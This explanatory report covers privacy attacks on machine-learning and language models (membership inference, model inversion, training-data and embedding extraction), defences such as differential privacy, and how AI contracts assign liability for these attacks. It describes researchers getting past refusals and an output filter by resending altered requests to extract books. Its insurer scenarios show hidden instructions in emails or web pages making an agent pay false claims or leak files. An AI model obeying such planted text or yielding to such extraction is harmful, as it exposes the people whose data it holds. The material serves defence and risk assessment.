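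In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on several datasets, including company emails, chat conversations and German encyclopedia articles. Their attacker had one shadow model, fine-tuned in the same way on other data from the same source. Without special protection, the attack's AUC averaged 0.98 for data unlike Pythia's original training text and 1.00 for data like it. A less demanding attack used the original Pythia model as its reference, so it needed no similar data. Its AUC still averaged 0.88 and 0.97 for the same two kinds of data.

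For the insurer, the part of the system trained on its own claims is therefore a greater risk than the developer's web data. However, these attacks need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a trained model reveals. The training has to involve some randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models. Let D be a training set that contains a certain record, D′ the same set without it, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every S,

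Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the more alike the two sets of outcomes must be. The other number, δ, allows for some chance that the limit fails. δ needs to be very small, because a provider that published one claim in full, chosen at random from the 50,000, would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of 1/50,000, or 0.00002.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be all the models for which a given attacker would say "member". Then the left-hand probability is the attacker's true-positive rate and the right-hand one is the false-positive rate, so

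TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 7.39 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.74%. This limit holds for any attack, however many shadow models the attacker trains and however much they already know about everyone else in the data. A defence that has only withstood the attacks tried on it offers no such guarantee.

The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. The table uses the same δ and false-positive rate, and also shows the highest precision an attacker could reach.

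| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can find | Highest precision, half of candidates members | Highest precision, one in 100 a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% | 88% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 99.9% | 91% |

Jebreel and Sánchez treat differential privacy as meaningful only when ε is 1 or less. A provider that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has told its customer very little. Even at ε = 2, someone who was 50% sure that a person's record was in the training data could become 88% sure, although that would happen for fewer than one member in 100.

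The unit of protection matters as much as ε. If the guarantee covers a single claim record at ε = 2 and a claimant has three such records in the data, the effective ε for that person is 6. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attack's maximum chance of detecting that the claimant's data was used then rises from 0.74% to about 40%. The insurer would therefore want the guarantee to cover each claimant rather than each claim.

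Differential privacy protects only the data used to train the model. It does not protect a document that the assistant retrieves and places in its input, so a prompt injection sent by email could still expose a claimant's file.

### How noisy training works and what it costs

In ordinary training, a record can push the model's weights as far as its error dictates. The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to cap that push and then blur it:

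1. The program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers stating how each weight should change to reduce the error on that record.
3. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to the limit. This is called clipping.
4. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, divides by the size of the batch and updates the weights.

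After clipping, the harp claim can't move the weights further than any other record could, and the noise hides whether it moved them at all. Each training step loses a little more privacy, so a separate calculation adds up the loss over the whole run to give the final ε.

The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, so it has less effect in a large batch. That favours companies with enormous datasets. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a Google model with 1 billion parameters this way from the start, using about 518,000 passages per step for 100,000 steps. When Google released it, it was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. An insurer with 50,000 claims cannot use batches nearly that large, so it has to accept more noise or a larger ε.

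VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues tested whether it would continue about a million training passages word for word, or nearly so, and found no case where it did. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested reproduced some.

Training with differential privacy considerably reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. It answered 11% of the questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On simple science questions, the figures were 52% and 71%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy explains only part of the gap, because VaultGemma also used the older training recipe of Gemma 2.

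Test scores may understate how much differential privacy harms work that depends on facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and then had it write articles. On AI topics newer than the model's original training data, an automated checker found 32.9% of its statements correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about those topics.

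Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with differential privacy made up false facts, although they had expected it to leave out rare ones. This probably happened because the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next tokens. A claims assistant trained this way might misstate an uncommon policy term in a letter to a claimant. Retrieval could supply the correct wording, but the privacy guarantee does not cover the retrieved documents.

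A provider can also use noisy training for fine-tuning alone. Sinha and colleagues warn that this gives a false sense of security, because the original training data stays unprotected. This matters less for the insurer, whose confidential records are used only in fine-tuning.

Marek and colleagues measured how well such fine-tuning protects data in practice. At ε = 8, the average AUC of their strongest attack fell from between 0.98 and 1.00 to between 0.73 and 0.78. The attack that needs less compute, which uses no shadow model, did little better than guessing. Since the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is extremely weak, the noise evidently protects better than anyone can prove. Protection also depended on the fine-tuning method. For data unlike the original training text, the AUC at ε = 8 was 0.87 when the researchers trained only the model's last layer, and 0.64 when they used LoRA, a common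 technique that trains a small set of added weights.

### Cheaper measures

The easiest measure is to return less information. If staff see a red flag instead of a confidence score of 0.92, an attacker with access to their screens can't run LiRA directly. The attacker can still send slightly altered copies of a claim and see how much has to change before the flag disappears, because a classifier's answer tends to be harder to change for records it trained on. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks using only labels can match the average accuracy of shadow-model attacks, but leave open whether they work at low false-positive rates. Without scores, staff can also no longer start with the most suspicious claims. Hiding the scores doesn't protect against anyone who can see inside the system, including the provider's own employees.

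Reducing overfitting, the tendency to fit the training records much better than new ones, usually harms the model less than differential privacy does and can even improve it. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways and attacked each with LiRA. For the middle row, they added standard techniques such as varying the images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. For the last row, they also started from a model already trained on a large public image collection.

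| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| With those measures and a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The last figure is below the 0.74% upper limit that differential privacy guarantees at ε = 2, and accuracy went up. But the figure is an average for one attack on one dataset. A stronger attack might identify more records, and an unusual record may be far more exposed than the average. On two other datasets, the measures against overfitting by themselves lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

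Starting from a pretrained model reduced leakage in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, while the fine-tuned language models that Marek and colleagues attacked leaked almost everything. Overfitting probably explains the difference. Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned for only five passes, took strong measures against overfitting, and compared the result with training from scratch on the same images. Fine-tuning can be fairly private if the provider stops early enough.

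A provider can check for overfitting by dividing the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records. For the three classifiers in the table, the ratios were 71, 1.9 and 1.4. Comparing accuracies is more familiar but less reliable, because Carlini and colleagues found two classifiers with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable to membership inference as the other.

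Removing duplicates matters for text. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, at a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 6% of the scientific papers included once in the training data, 14% of those included twice, 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times. The last figures are rough, because each group had only about 100 pairs. Hayes and colleagues saw almost no benefit from removing duplicates, but they removed only about 4% of a web dataset and measured the average effect. The insurer's files probably contain far more repetition. An email exchange about a disputed claim may quote the claimant's first message eight times, and unless the provider removes the quotations, the model will train on that message eight times in a single pass.

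The insurer can also leave its most sensitive claims out of the training data. If the fraud classifier mainly needs to learn about motor and household claims, including disability claims adds privacy risk and does little to improve the classifier. If the insurer leaves them out, no attack can correctly show that the classifier trained on them.

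## Model inversion and the extraction of training data

Unlike membership inference, model inversion and training-data extraction are used to obtain content the attacker doesn't already have. Inversion reconstructs features of the training data, such as a face or a genetic marker, while extraction recovers actual passages.

Security guides often group these attacks with others, and a contract based on such a guide may do the same. In its advice on limiting queries, OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange guide, puts model inversion and membership inference in one item and the extraction of training data or model parameters in another. This grouping is reasonable for a defence that slows all of these attacks, but the losses they cause are quite different. Vassilev and colleagues list copying a model and extracting its prompt as separate attacks.

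| Event | What the attacker gets | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Features of the training data | A picture of a typical fraudulent claim, or one missing detail of a real claim |
| Training-data extraction | Passages of the training data | The assistant writes out a letter from one of the 50,000 claims |
| Membership inference | A yes or no about a record the attacker holds | A former business partner learns that a claim was in the training data |
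| Copying the model | A working imitation | A rival uses the fraud classifier's answers to train its own |
| Disclosure of a document | Text from the model's input | The assistant quotes another claimant's file that it has just looked up |

Disclosing a document does not involve training, so the provider can fix it by correcting access rights. Copying the model mainly harms its owner, but it can also put the insurer's claimants at risk, because an attacker can query a private copy without limits or monitoring.

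### Working backwards from a drug dose

Model inversion got its name from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is dangerous in the wrong dose. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so researchers had built formulas that predict it from age, weight, other medicines and two genetic markers. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained such a formula on data from 2,644 patients. They then tested whether an attacker who knew a patient's basic details and actual dose could use the formula to infer one of the genetic markers.

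The attacker tries each possible variant of the marker, v, and gives it a weight:

weight(v) = (share of patients with v) × (likelihood of the real dose, given the dose the model predicts for v)

Suppose the three variants occur in 36%, 34% and 30% of patients, and the model predicts that one patient would need a weekly dose of 42 milligrams with the first variant, 35 with the second and 21 with the third. The patient actually takes 22 milligrams. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 milligrams, the variants have probabilities of about 4%, 22% and 74%, so the attacker picks the third.

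For one marker, the attack was right about 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict that marker did only about five percentage points better. For the other marker, the attack was no more accurate than guessing. Differential privacy strong enough to stop the attack made the doses so inaccurate that, in simulated trials, more patients died than under standard treatment.

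### Searching for a face

An attacker cannot feasibly try every possible value for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a search instead. They trained classifiers to recognise 40 people from seven photographs each. Given a picture, a classifier returned a confidence for every name. The attacker had access to the classifier and knew a person's name, but had no picture of that person.

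1. The attacker's program starts with a blank image.
2. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence in the chosen name.
3. It adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that confidence.
4. It repeats this until the confidence is high enough or stops rising.

This attack adjusts a picture to fit a trained model's weights, which is the reverse of training. It took 1.4 seconds against the simplest of three classifiers. Fredrikson and colleagues showed the resulting faces to online workers, who had to pick the person from five photographs or say that the person was absent. The workers were right about 75% of the time, compared with under 20% for guessing. The attack produced blurrier faces from the other two classifiers, which were more complex networks.

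Later attacks also worked on deep networks. *The Secret Revealer* achieved high success rates by using a generative model to guide the search. Such a model can produce a realistic face even if the attack extracts little from the target classifier, so a sharp image may not closely resemble the person in the training data.

### What is typical of a group and what belongs to one person

A face recogniser is an unusually good target for model inversion because each of its categories is a person. The insurer's fraud classifier has only two categories, fraudulent and honest. A search for the input with the highest fraud confidence would produce a claim that no claimant ever sent, with a new policy, a round-number bill and every other warning sign. A fraudster might learn from it what to avoid, but it would not expose any claimant's information.

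Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argued during a dispute over US census data that inferring something about a person from general findings does not violate that person's privacy. For example, medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a Mr S smokes can infer that he has a raised risk. The inference holds even if Mr S never took part in any study, so the research did not violate his privacy. If it did, they argue, science itself would count as a privacy attack.

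By this standard, most of what the warfarin attack revealed was general scientific knowledge. The attack was about three percentage points more accurate for patients whose records had trained the model than for other patients. Roughly 19 of the 22 points it gained over guessing would therefore also have applied to someone whose data the model had never used.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, similarly found that attacks using only a model's answers rarely revealed anything that an attacker could not have worked out from population statistics. But they don't think group patterns are harmless, because an attacker may have no other source for the statistics. In one test on Texas hospital records, they checked the 100 people whom an attacker considered most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, the attacker was right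 about 62% of them without the model and 64% with access to its internals. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. Most outsiders have few insurance claims to learn from, so they would be more like the attacker with 50 records.

Being in the training data harms people to the extent that it exposes them more than similar people who are not in it, and the difference can be large. The 2015 study also attacked decision trees trained on surveys, one of which asked about marital infidelity. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and these trees included a count of the respondents who had followed each path. With those counts, the attack produced no false positives for people in the survey but was much less precise for everyone else. This is probably because few respondents followed some paths, so a count could almost reveal one person's answer.

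A reconstruction exposes one person when the model holds details specific to that person. A large neural network can retain such details from an unusual record, such as the claim for a stolen harp. The provider could also create this risk by adding a feature that recognises policyholders by voice, because each policyholder would then be a separate category.

A confidence score can also reveal something about a claim that the classifier never trained on. Suppose a repair garage can query the classifier, sees that a customer's claim scored 2.4, and knows everything in it except whether the insurer has rejected that customer before. The garage submits one version of the claim with a previous rejection and one without. If one scores 2.4 and the other 1.3, the garage can infer that the version scoring 2.4 matches the customer's history.

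### How a language model memorises text

A language model can memorise passages from its training documents without keeping a file of them. It has memorised a passage if it gives that passage a much higher probability than comparable text it has never seen. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences in token probability compound. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce a given 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 0.95 per token it will do so 8% of the time, and at 0.99, 61%.

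Each time a passage appears in training, the program adjusts the weights to make the same tokens more likely. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which memorisation increased with both the number of copies and the size of the model. A famous novel may appear many times in a developer's web data, in whole or in part, whereas a claimant's letter usually appears once in the insurer's files, unless later emails quote it.

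The usual test gives the model 50 tokens from a known training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50, which is about 37 words. Shorter matches can be misleading. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter model for only the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It got them right for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of comparable passages it had not. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable wording. Insurance letters contain a lot of predictable wording, so an assistant that writes "I enclose the receipt and two photographs" hasn't necessarily memorised anyone's claim.

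Cooper and colleagues propose setting the threshold with matched text that the model has not seen. The provider could keep 999 claims out of training, measure how strongly the model predicts each one, and compare a training claim with them:

p = (1 + number of withheld claims that score at least as high) / 1,000

If the training claim beats all 999, p is 0.001, which is good evidence that the model memorised it. But if the provider tested all 50,000 claims at that level, about 50 could pass by chance even if the model had memorised none of them.

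A model can also memorise text that nobody could extract in practice. For books and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the calibrated probability threshold for counting a 50-token passage as memorised was as low as 10^−27. This is equivalent to a probability of about 0.29 per token, which is high for 50 consecutive tokens of a novel. But an attacker sampling at random would need about 10^27 attempts to produce such a passage once.

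### Books recovered from commercial models

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that language models could reproduce training text word for word. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, using a repetitive prompt unrelated to the extracted text. The longest passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

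Ahmed and colleagues then tried to recover whole books. In August and September 2025 they tested 13 books on four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

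| Model | Altered requests sent | Follow-up requests | Cost of follow-ups | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced four books almost in full, two of them still in copyright. The method failed at the first step on a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, which suggests that the models were recalling the other books rather than guessing well.

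The researchers notified the four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but at the end of the 90 days the method still worked on some of the systems. These figures are not a reliable guide to the newer models the developers have since released.

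Fine-tuning can bring back text that a model has stopped producing. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, in one experiment using only Haruki Murakami's novels. They then gave the models summaries of other authors' books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of a test book; afterwards, the longest match exceeded 460. Liu and colleagues also reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

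Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that percentage because it counts any match of five consecutive words and adds up the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The prompts also contain detailed summaries of the book, which can supply names and phrases that count as recalled text. Anyone putting the fragments in order would need a copy of the book. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that the long matches are real extraction.

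Liu and colleagues' breakdown largely supports this criticism. In the tests on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, matches covered an average of 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or about 2.7% of the average book, were in matches of more than 50 words. There were striking exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's long matches covered 69% of the text. The researchers compared their results with matches between unrelated books, but did not make the comparison Cooper recommends, with books published after the models were trained. Their evidence shows that fine-tuning can recover long passages from some well-known books, but not that it can recover most of a typical book.

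Liu and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 405B matters more to the insurer. Meta released both a raw version of this model, which reproduced a lot of book text, and a version trained as an assistant, which reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami's novels brought most of the reproduction back. A provider that fine-tunes a developer's model may therefore remove some of the developer's protection without meaning to. In a separate test on the other three models, fine-tuning on machine-written stories had a much weaker effect, so the outcome depends on the data. None of the tests used data like insurance claims.

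Extracting famous novels from a model is weak evidence that an attacker could extract a letter the model saw once. Text repeated across the insurer's own files is a greater concern. Even with repeated text, an attacker who gets the assistant to write out claims would probably receive some invented ones, with names and diagnoses, and could not easily tell which were real.

### Recovering text from embeddings

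A retrieval index usually stores an embedding of each passage, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers representing its meaning. Similar passages get similar numbers, so a search for "cost of fixing a windscreen" can find a repair estimate that uses none of those words. An attacker can therefore test a guess at a passage's content by comparing the guess's embedding with the stored one, even though people cannot read the numbers and customers often treat them as anonymous.

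Suppose an outsider copies the insurer's index and has access to the same embedding model. The outsider writes "Anna Berg, disability claim, depression", calculates its embedding and compares it with those in the index. If one is close, the outsider changes a detail and keeps any change that brings the two embeddings closer. A near miss would give no such clue if the index held file hashes instead. Software could quickly try a list of 200 possible diagnoses for a known claimant.

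An embedding has room for a great deal of text. A thousand 32-bit numbers take up 32,000 bits, while a 100-word passage of about 600 characters takes up 4,800 bits as plain text. An attacker still may not be able to recover every word, because a longer passage has to fit more details into the same thousand numbers. A policy number is probably harder to recover than a diagnosis because it contributes little to the meaning. Many indexes also store the original passages beside the embeddings, where a thief can read them directly.

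The insurer should therefore treat embeddings as confidential whenever the documents are. The provider can check each user's rights before a search, keep different customers' indexes apart, and delete a passage's embedding when the insurer deletes the passage. OWASP recommends logging every change to the index and which passages each search returns. It advises against logging the text itself, because claims could then leak from the log too.

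### Which defences hold up

Removing duplicates from training data can reduce the risk of both extraction and membership inference, provided the software also catches near-copies, such as a quoted email with a new signature. Some risk remains because a model can memorise an unusual passage that appears only once.

An output filter compares the model's answer with protected text and blocks long matches. Ahmed and colleagues got past such a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing the settings and the wording of their requests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking for shorter answers was enough to avoid refusals. A filter that checks each answer separately can miss a letter that is revealed in pieces over ten answers, and one that looks for exact matches can miss a letter with a few words changed. To protect the insurer's claims, the filter also needs access to them, so the provider has another copy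 to secure. If the filter visibly blocks an answer, the block suggests that the text was real.

For classifiers, the equivalent measure is to reveal less about the confidence score. In the 2015 study, rounding scores to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed face unrecognisable. But Ye and Zhu (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, reconstructed recognisable records from a classifier that returned no scores. Their method uses the classifier's errors to estimate how far records lie from the boundary between categories, then estimates the missing scores from those distances.

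Developers can also train a classifier to resist inversion, but this can make its scores less reliable. Zhang and Lan (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that three such defences made face classifiers highly confident about people they had never seen. The attacker's search then stops early, because it reaches high confidence long before it reaches the right face. In the fraud classifier, the same effect could send staff many unfamiliar but legitimate claims scored at 0.95. Zhang and Lan had better results with Input Mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of pairs of examples. It gave the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight settings without adding to the overconfidence.

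How much a query limit helps depends on the attack, and it doesn't help at all once someone has a copy of the model. Without access to a face classifier's internals, an attacker needs about two queries per pixel for each step of the 2015 search, or some 20,600 for a 10,304-pixel image. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one step would take about three weeks. For a fraud classifier with 30 inputs, a step takes about 60 queries, so the same limit would allow 16 steps a day. Extraction can need even fewer queries: the 52 follow-up requests that recovered most of a novel from Grok 3 could look like an afternoon of ordinary use. OWASP recommends an overall limit as well as one per user, since an attacker may open many accounts.

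Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. As with poisoning, retraining without those records works if no copies remain in the data. Quicker methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the text, but the text may still be recoverable. In the Llama experiment, assistant training had also stopped the model from producing book text, and fine-tuning made it produce the text again. A provider that uses a quick method should therefore fine-tune a copy of the adjusted model and test it again. A contractual promise to delete data should state whether it covers models already trained on that data.

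A model cannot memorise data it was not trained on, so keeping data out of training is the most dependable defence against extraction. The insurer can usually keep every claim in the training data if it replaces names, addresses and policy numbers with placeholders before handing the records over, and removes the diagnosis where the model doesn't need it. If the assistant needs those details to answer a claimant, it can look them up, although that exposes them to prompt injection. A model can still reveal patterns that apply to someone whose record was left out. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the most vulnerable records from their training data, attackers with access to the model's internals could still infer sensitive details.

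## What AI contracts say about losses from these attacks

Few AI contracts mention prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference or model inversion. Most providers rely on general clauses, which apply to an attack just as they do to a software bug or a wrong answer. Together, these clauses leave nearly all the loss with the customer.

### How often contracts name the attacks

The liability clauses in four companies' standard terms for business customers do not name any of these attacks. The terms are OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Docker's subscription agreement (2026, last updated on 26 August), and the *Master Services Agreement* (2026) of Cognition, which sells AI agents that write code. Scott & Scott's *Service Attachment for Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a law firm's template for IT service firms, does not name them in its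 liability clauses either.

Two smaller firms do mention prompt injection. Methodology IT's *Service Attachment for Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) includes "prompt-injection mitigation where applicable" among the firm's tasks for clients that use Microsoft 365 Copilot or similar products, but does not promise that the mitigation will work. SafePrompt sells protection against prompt injection, and its *Terms of Service* limit its liability for such attacks.

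No liability clause in these seven sets of terms mentions data poisoning, membership inference or model inversion. Seven contracts are too few for a reliable percentage, and the security documents that some of them incorporate may go into more detail.

Lawyers know the names of these attacks. *The Risk Landscape*, an article by the US law firm Ward and Smith, warns buyers about model inversion, prompt injection and data poisoning. Providers probably leave the names out of their contracts because general wording protects them better. If a contract listed three attacks, a customer could argue that the disclaimer did not cover a fourth.

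Providers sometimes describe an attack's result without naming the attack. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes an addendum, effective 15 May 2026, in which Predictive Index warns that the AI may reveal a customer's prompts "to someone else" and that complete deletion may not be feasible. This warning would cover a model that memorised a prompt and later reproduced it. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the quoted words are clear enough.

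### How general wording covers each attack

| Attack | General wording that could cover it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An AI agent's actions count as the customer's own | Docker |
| Prompt injection | No responsibility for security failures caused by third-party content | OpenAI |
| Data poisoning | No responsibility for limitations due to poor data from the client or in the datasets used | Scott & Scott |
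| Membership inference and model inversion | No liability for a breach of data or system security | Cognition |
| All four | Supply "as is", no liability for consequential loss, and a cap | OpenAI, Anthropic, Docker, Cognition |

If the fraud ring's planted claims ruined the insurer's classifier, a provider using the Scott & Scott template would invoke its exclusion for poor-quality client data. The insurer could reply that its records accurately showed what claimants had written and staff had decided. But the exclusion also covers limitations "inherent in used datasets", so the provider could rely on it even if the provider or the model developer had chosen the poisoned data.

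Membership inference is the hardest of the four to fit into these exclusions. The Scott & Scott template excludes unauthorised access and security breaches, but someone who sends permitted queries and studies the confidence scores has not broken into anything. It also excludes unpredictable AI behaviour, but the classifier returns scores as the provider designed it to. The insurer might avoid both exclusions and still face the "as is" clause and any cap in the main contract.

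The template's security exclusion may be narrower than it looks. The list of exclusions applies to "failures to provide Services", which could mean only that the provider is not to blame for interruptions. The exclusion would then not cover a leak of claims data that happened while the assistant was running normally. The template also commits the provider to "robust security measures" to protect the client's data, and a court or arbitrator would have to reconcile that promise with the exclusion.

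Firms reuse wording like this. Preferred Office's *Service Attachment for Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) appears to be an earlier version of the same template. Methodology IT uses a similar structure but has no general exclusion for security breaches, and it excludes unpredictable behaviour only where that is "characteristic of the underlying technology". Prompt injection arguably meets that test, because current language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

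### Is a hostile web page the customer's input?

Contracts commonly make customers responsible for their inputs, and a broad definition of input can include an attacker's text. Anthropic defines inputs as "submissions to the Services by Customer or its Users". Suppose the provider built the claims assistant on an Anthropic model, and its software sends each emailed claim to the model. The email is then the provider's submission, even though a stranger wrote it and nobody at the provider has read it. It would be harder to call a hostile page the provider's submission if a search tool on Anthropic's own servers fetched it while the model was answering.

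Docker's broader definition of input to an AI feature covers any material supplied "by or on behalf of Customer or a User", and a user of AI features can be "a human or AI Agent". Suppose an employee asks an agent to research a software package, and the agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions and passes the page's text to the model. Because the agent counts as a user, on a literal reading a user provided that text, even if nobody at the customer wrote, read or approved it.

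The customer could object that the page's author provided the text and wasn't acting for anyone else. Docker's definition of AI features also includes agents, so the agent would be both the user that provided the page and the feature that received it. Docker treats all input as customer data, and the customer warrants that it has every right needed to use that data. Read literally, the terms would therefore have the odd result that a customer breaks its warranty whenever its agent reads a page it has no licence to use.

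Docker's wording probably covers a page that the customer's own agent passes to a Docker feature, since Docker's definition of a user includes agents. There is a weaker case for covering text that Docker's own assistant fetches. In the Ask Gordon flaw that Pillar Security found, the first planted text was in Docker's public catalogue. Docker would have to argue that its assistant supplied such text to itself on the customer's behalf in order to call it the customer's input.

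If the page is input, the customer is "solely responsible" for its integrity and legality. The customer must also pay Docker's losses if a third party claims that the page violates that party's privacy or intellectual property. But whether the page is input does not affect who bears the loss when the agent acts on the hidden instructions, because a separate clause covers agents' actions.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

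Under that clause, the customer is responsible for an agent's actions "as if Customer had performed them directly", even if nobody authorised or could have foreseen them. For example, if hidden text makes an agent send the customer's files to a stranger, the customer is responsible as if it had sent them itself. Docker also disclaims all liability for "any autonomous or semi-autonomous action" and gives this disclaimer priority over the rest of the agreement.

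OpenAI's wording is milder. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for actions that agents take "on your behalf", for transactions, and for oversight that suits the task. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, dates these rules to 30 September. A customer could argue that an agent obeying an attacker was not acting on its behalf. OpenAI could answer that the customer chose what access and authority to give the agent, a choice the same clause leaves to the customer.

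Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all inputs and "all Actions". Its commercial terms have no matching sentence about actions, but they make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, which may have the same effect.

Splunk, which sells software for searching and monitoring company data, seems to accept more liability. According to PromptArmor, customers must review and approve what Splunk's agents do, but Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features, for its own gross negligence or misconduct, and for breaking its explicit obligations. A dispute over prompt injection might depend on what counts as a defect. Splunk could argue that every current language model is susceptible to some degree. That argument would be weaker for a product that let an agent use powerful tools without asking permission, as Ask Gordon once did.

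Other companies' websites that a customer's agent uses may have similar terms. PromptArmor reports that JPMorgan Chase holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". If the insurer's assistant made payments through a bank with such terms, both the provider and the bank could say that the insurer was responsible for the agent.

### How the clauses work together

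Suppose the insurer has signed terms modelled on Docker's. Hidden instructions in emails make the assistant pay false claims and send other claimants' diagnoses to the attacker. The insurer asks the provider for compensation, and the provider can cite several clauses in its defence.

1. The emails were the insurer's input, so the insurer was responsible for their content.
2. The provider supplied the assistant "as is" and never promised that it would be secure.
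3. The assistant's payments and messages count as the insurer's own acts.
4. Even if the provider is liable, it does not owe consequential loss, such as business lost after news of the leak.
5. The provider owes no more than the last 12 months' fees for whatever loss remains.
6. If claimants sue the provider over the leak, the insurer must pay for the defence and any damages.

The third answer alone could defeat the claim. The fourth could also exclude more losses than it first appears to, because Docker lists "failure of security mechanisms" among consequential damages. The exclusion may cover only the indirect effects of a security failure. But it could also be read to treat any loss from a security failure as consequential, in which case the provider would not owe the insurer even the money paid on false claims.

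Docker also treats hacking as a possible force majeure event, an event outside a party's reasonable control that excuses a failure to perform. A provider with such a clause could argue that the emails were an attack beyond its control. The insurer would answer that the provider chose to connect a payment system to a model that reads strangers' emails.

The indemnity can leave the insurer worse off than if it had made no claim. Docker's customers must cover third-party claims over any action by an agent that they or their users started, or that operates on their behalf. A hijacked agent might not be operating on the customer's behalf, but the indemnity could still apply because a user started it. Docker's liability cap protects only Docker, so it doesn't limit what the customer owes.

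| Terms | Most the provider owes | Does a cap limit the customer's indemnity? | Does the cap apply to the provider's gross negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments | No | No |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | No | Yes, as far as the law allows |
| Docker | 12 months' payments for the service concerned | No | Yes, as far as the law allows |
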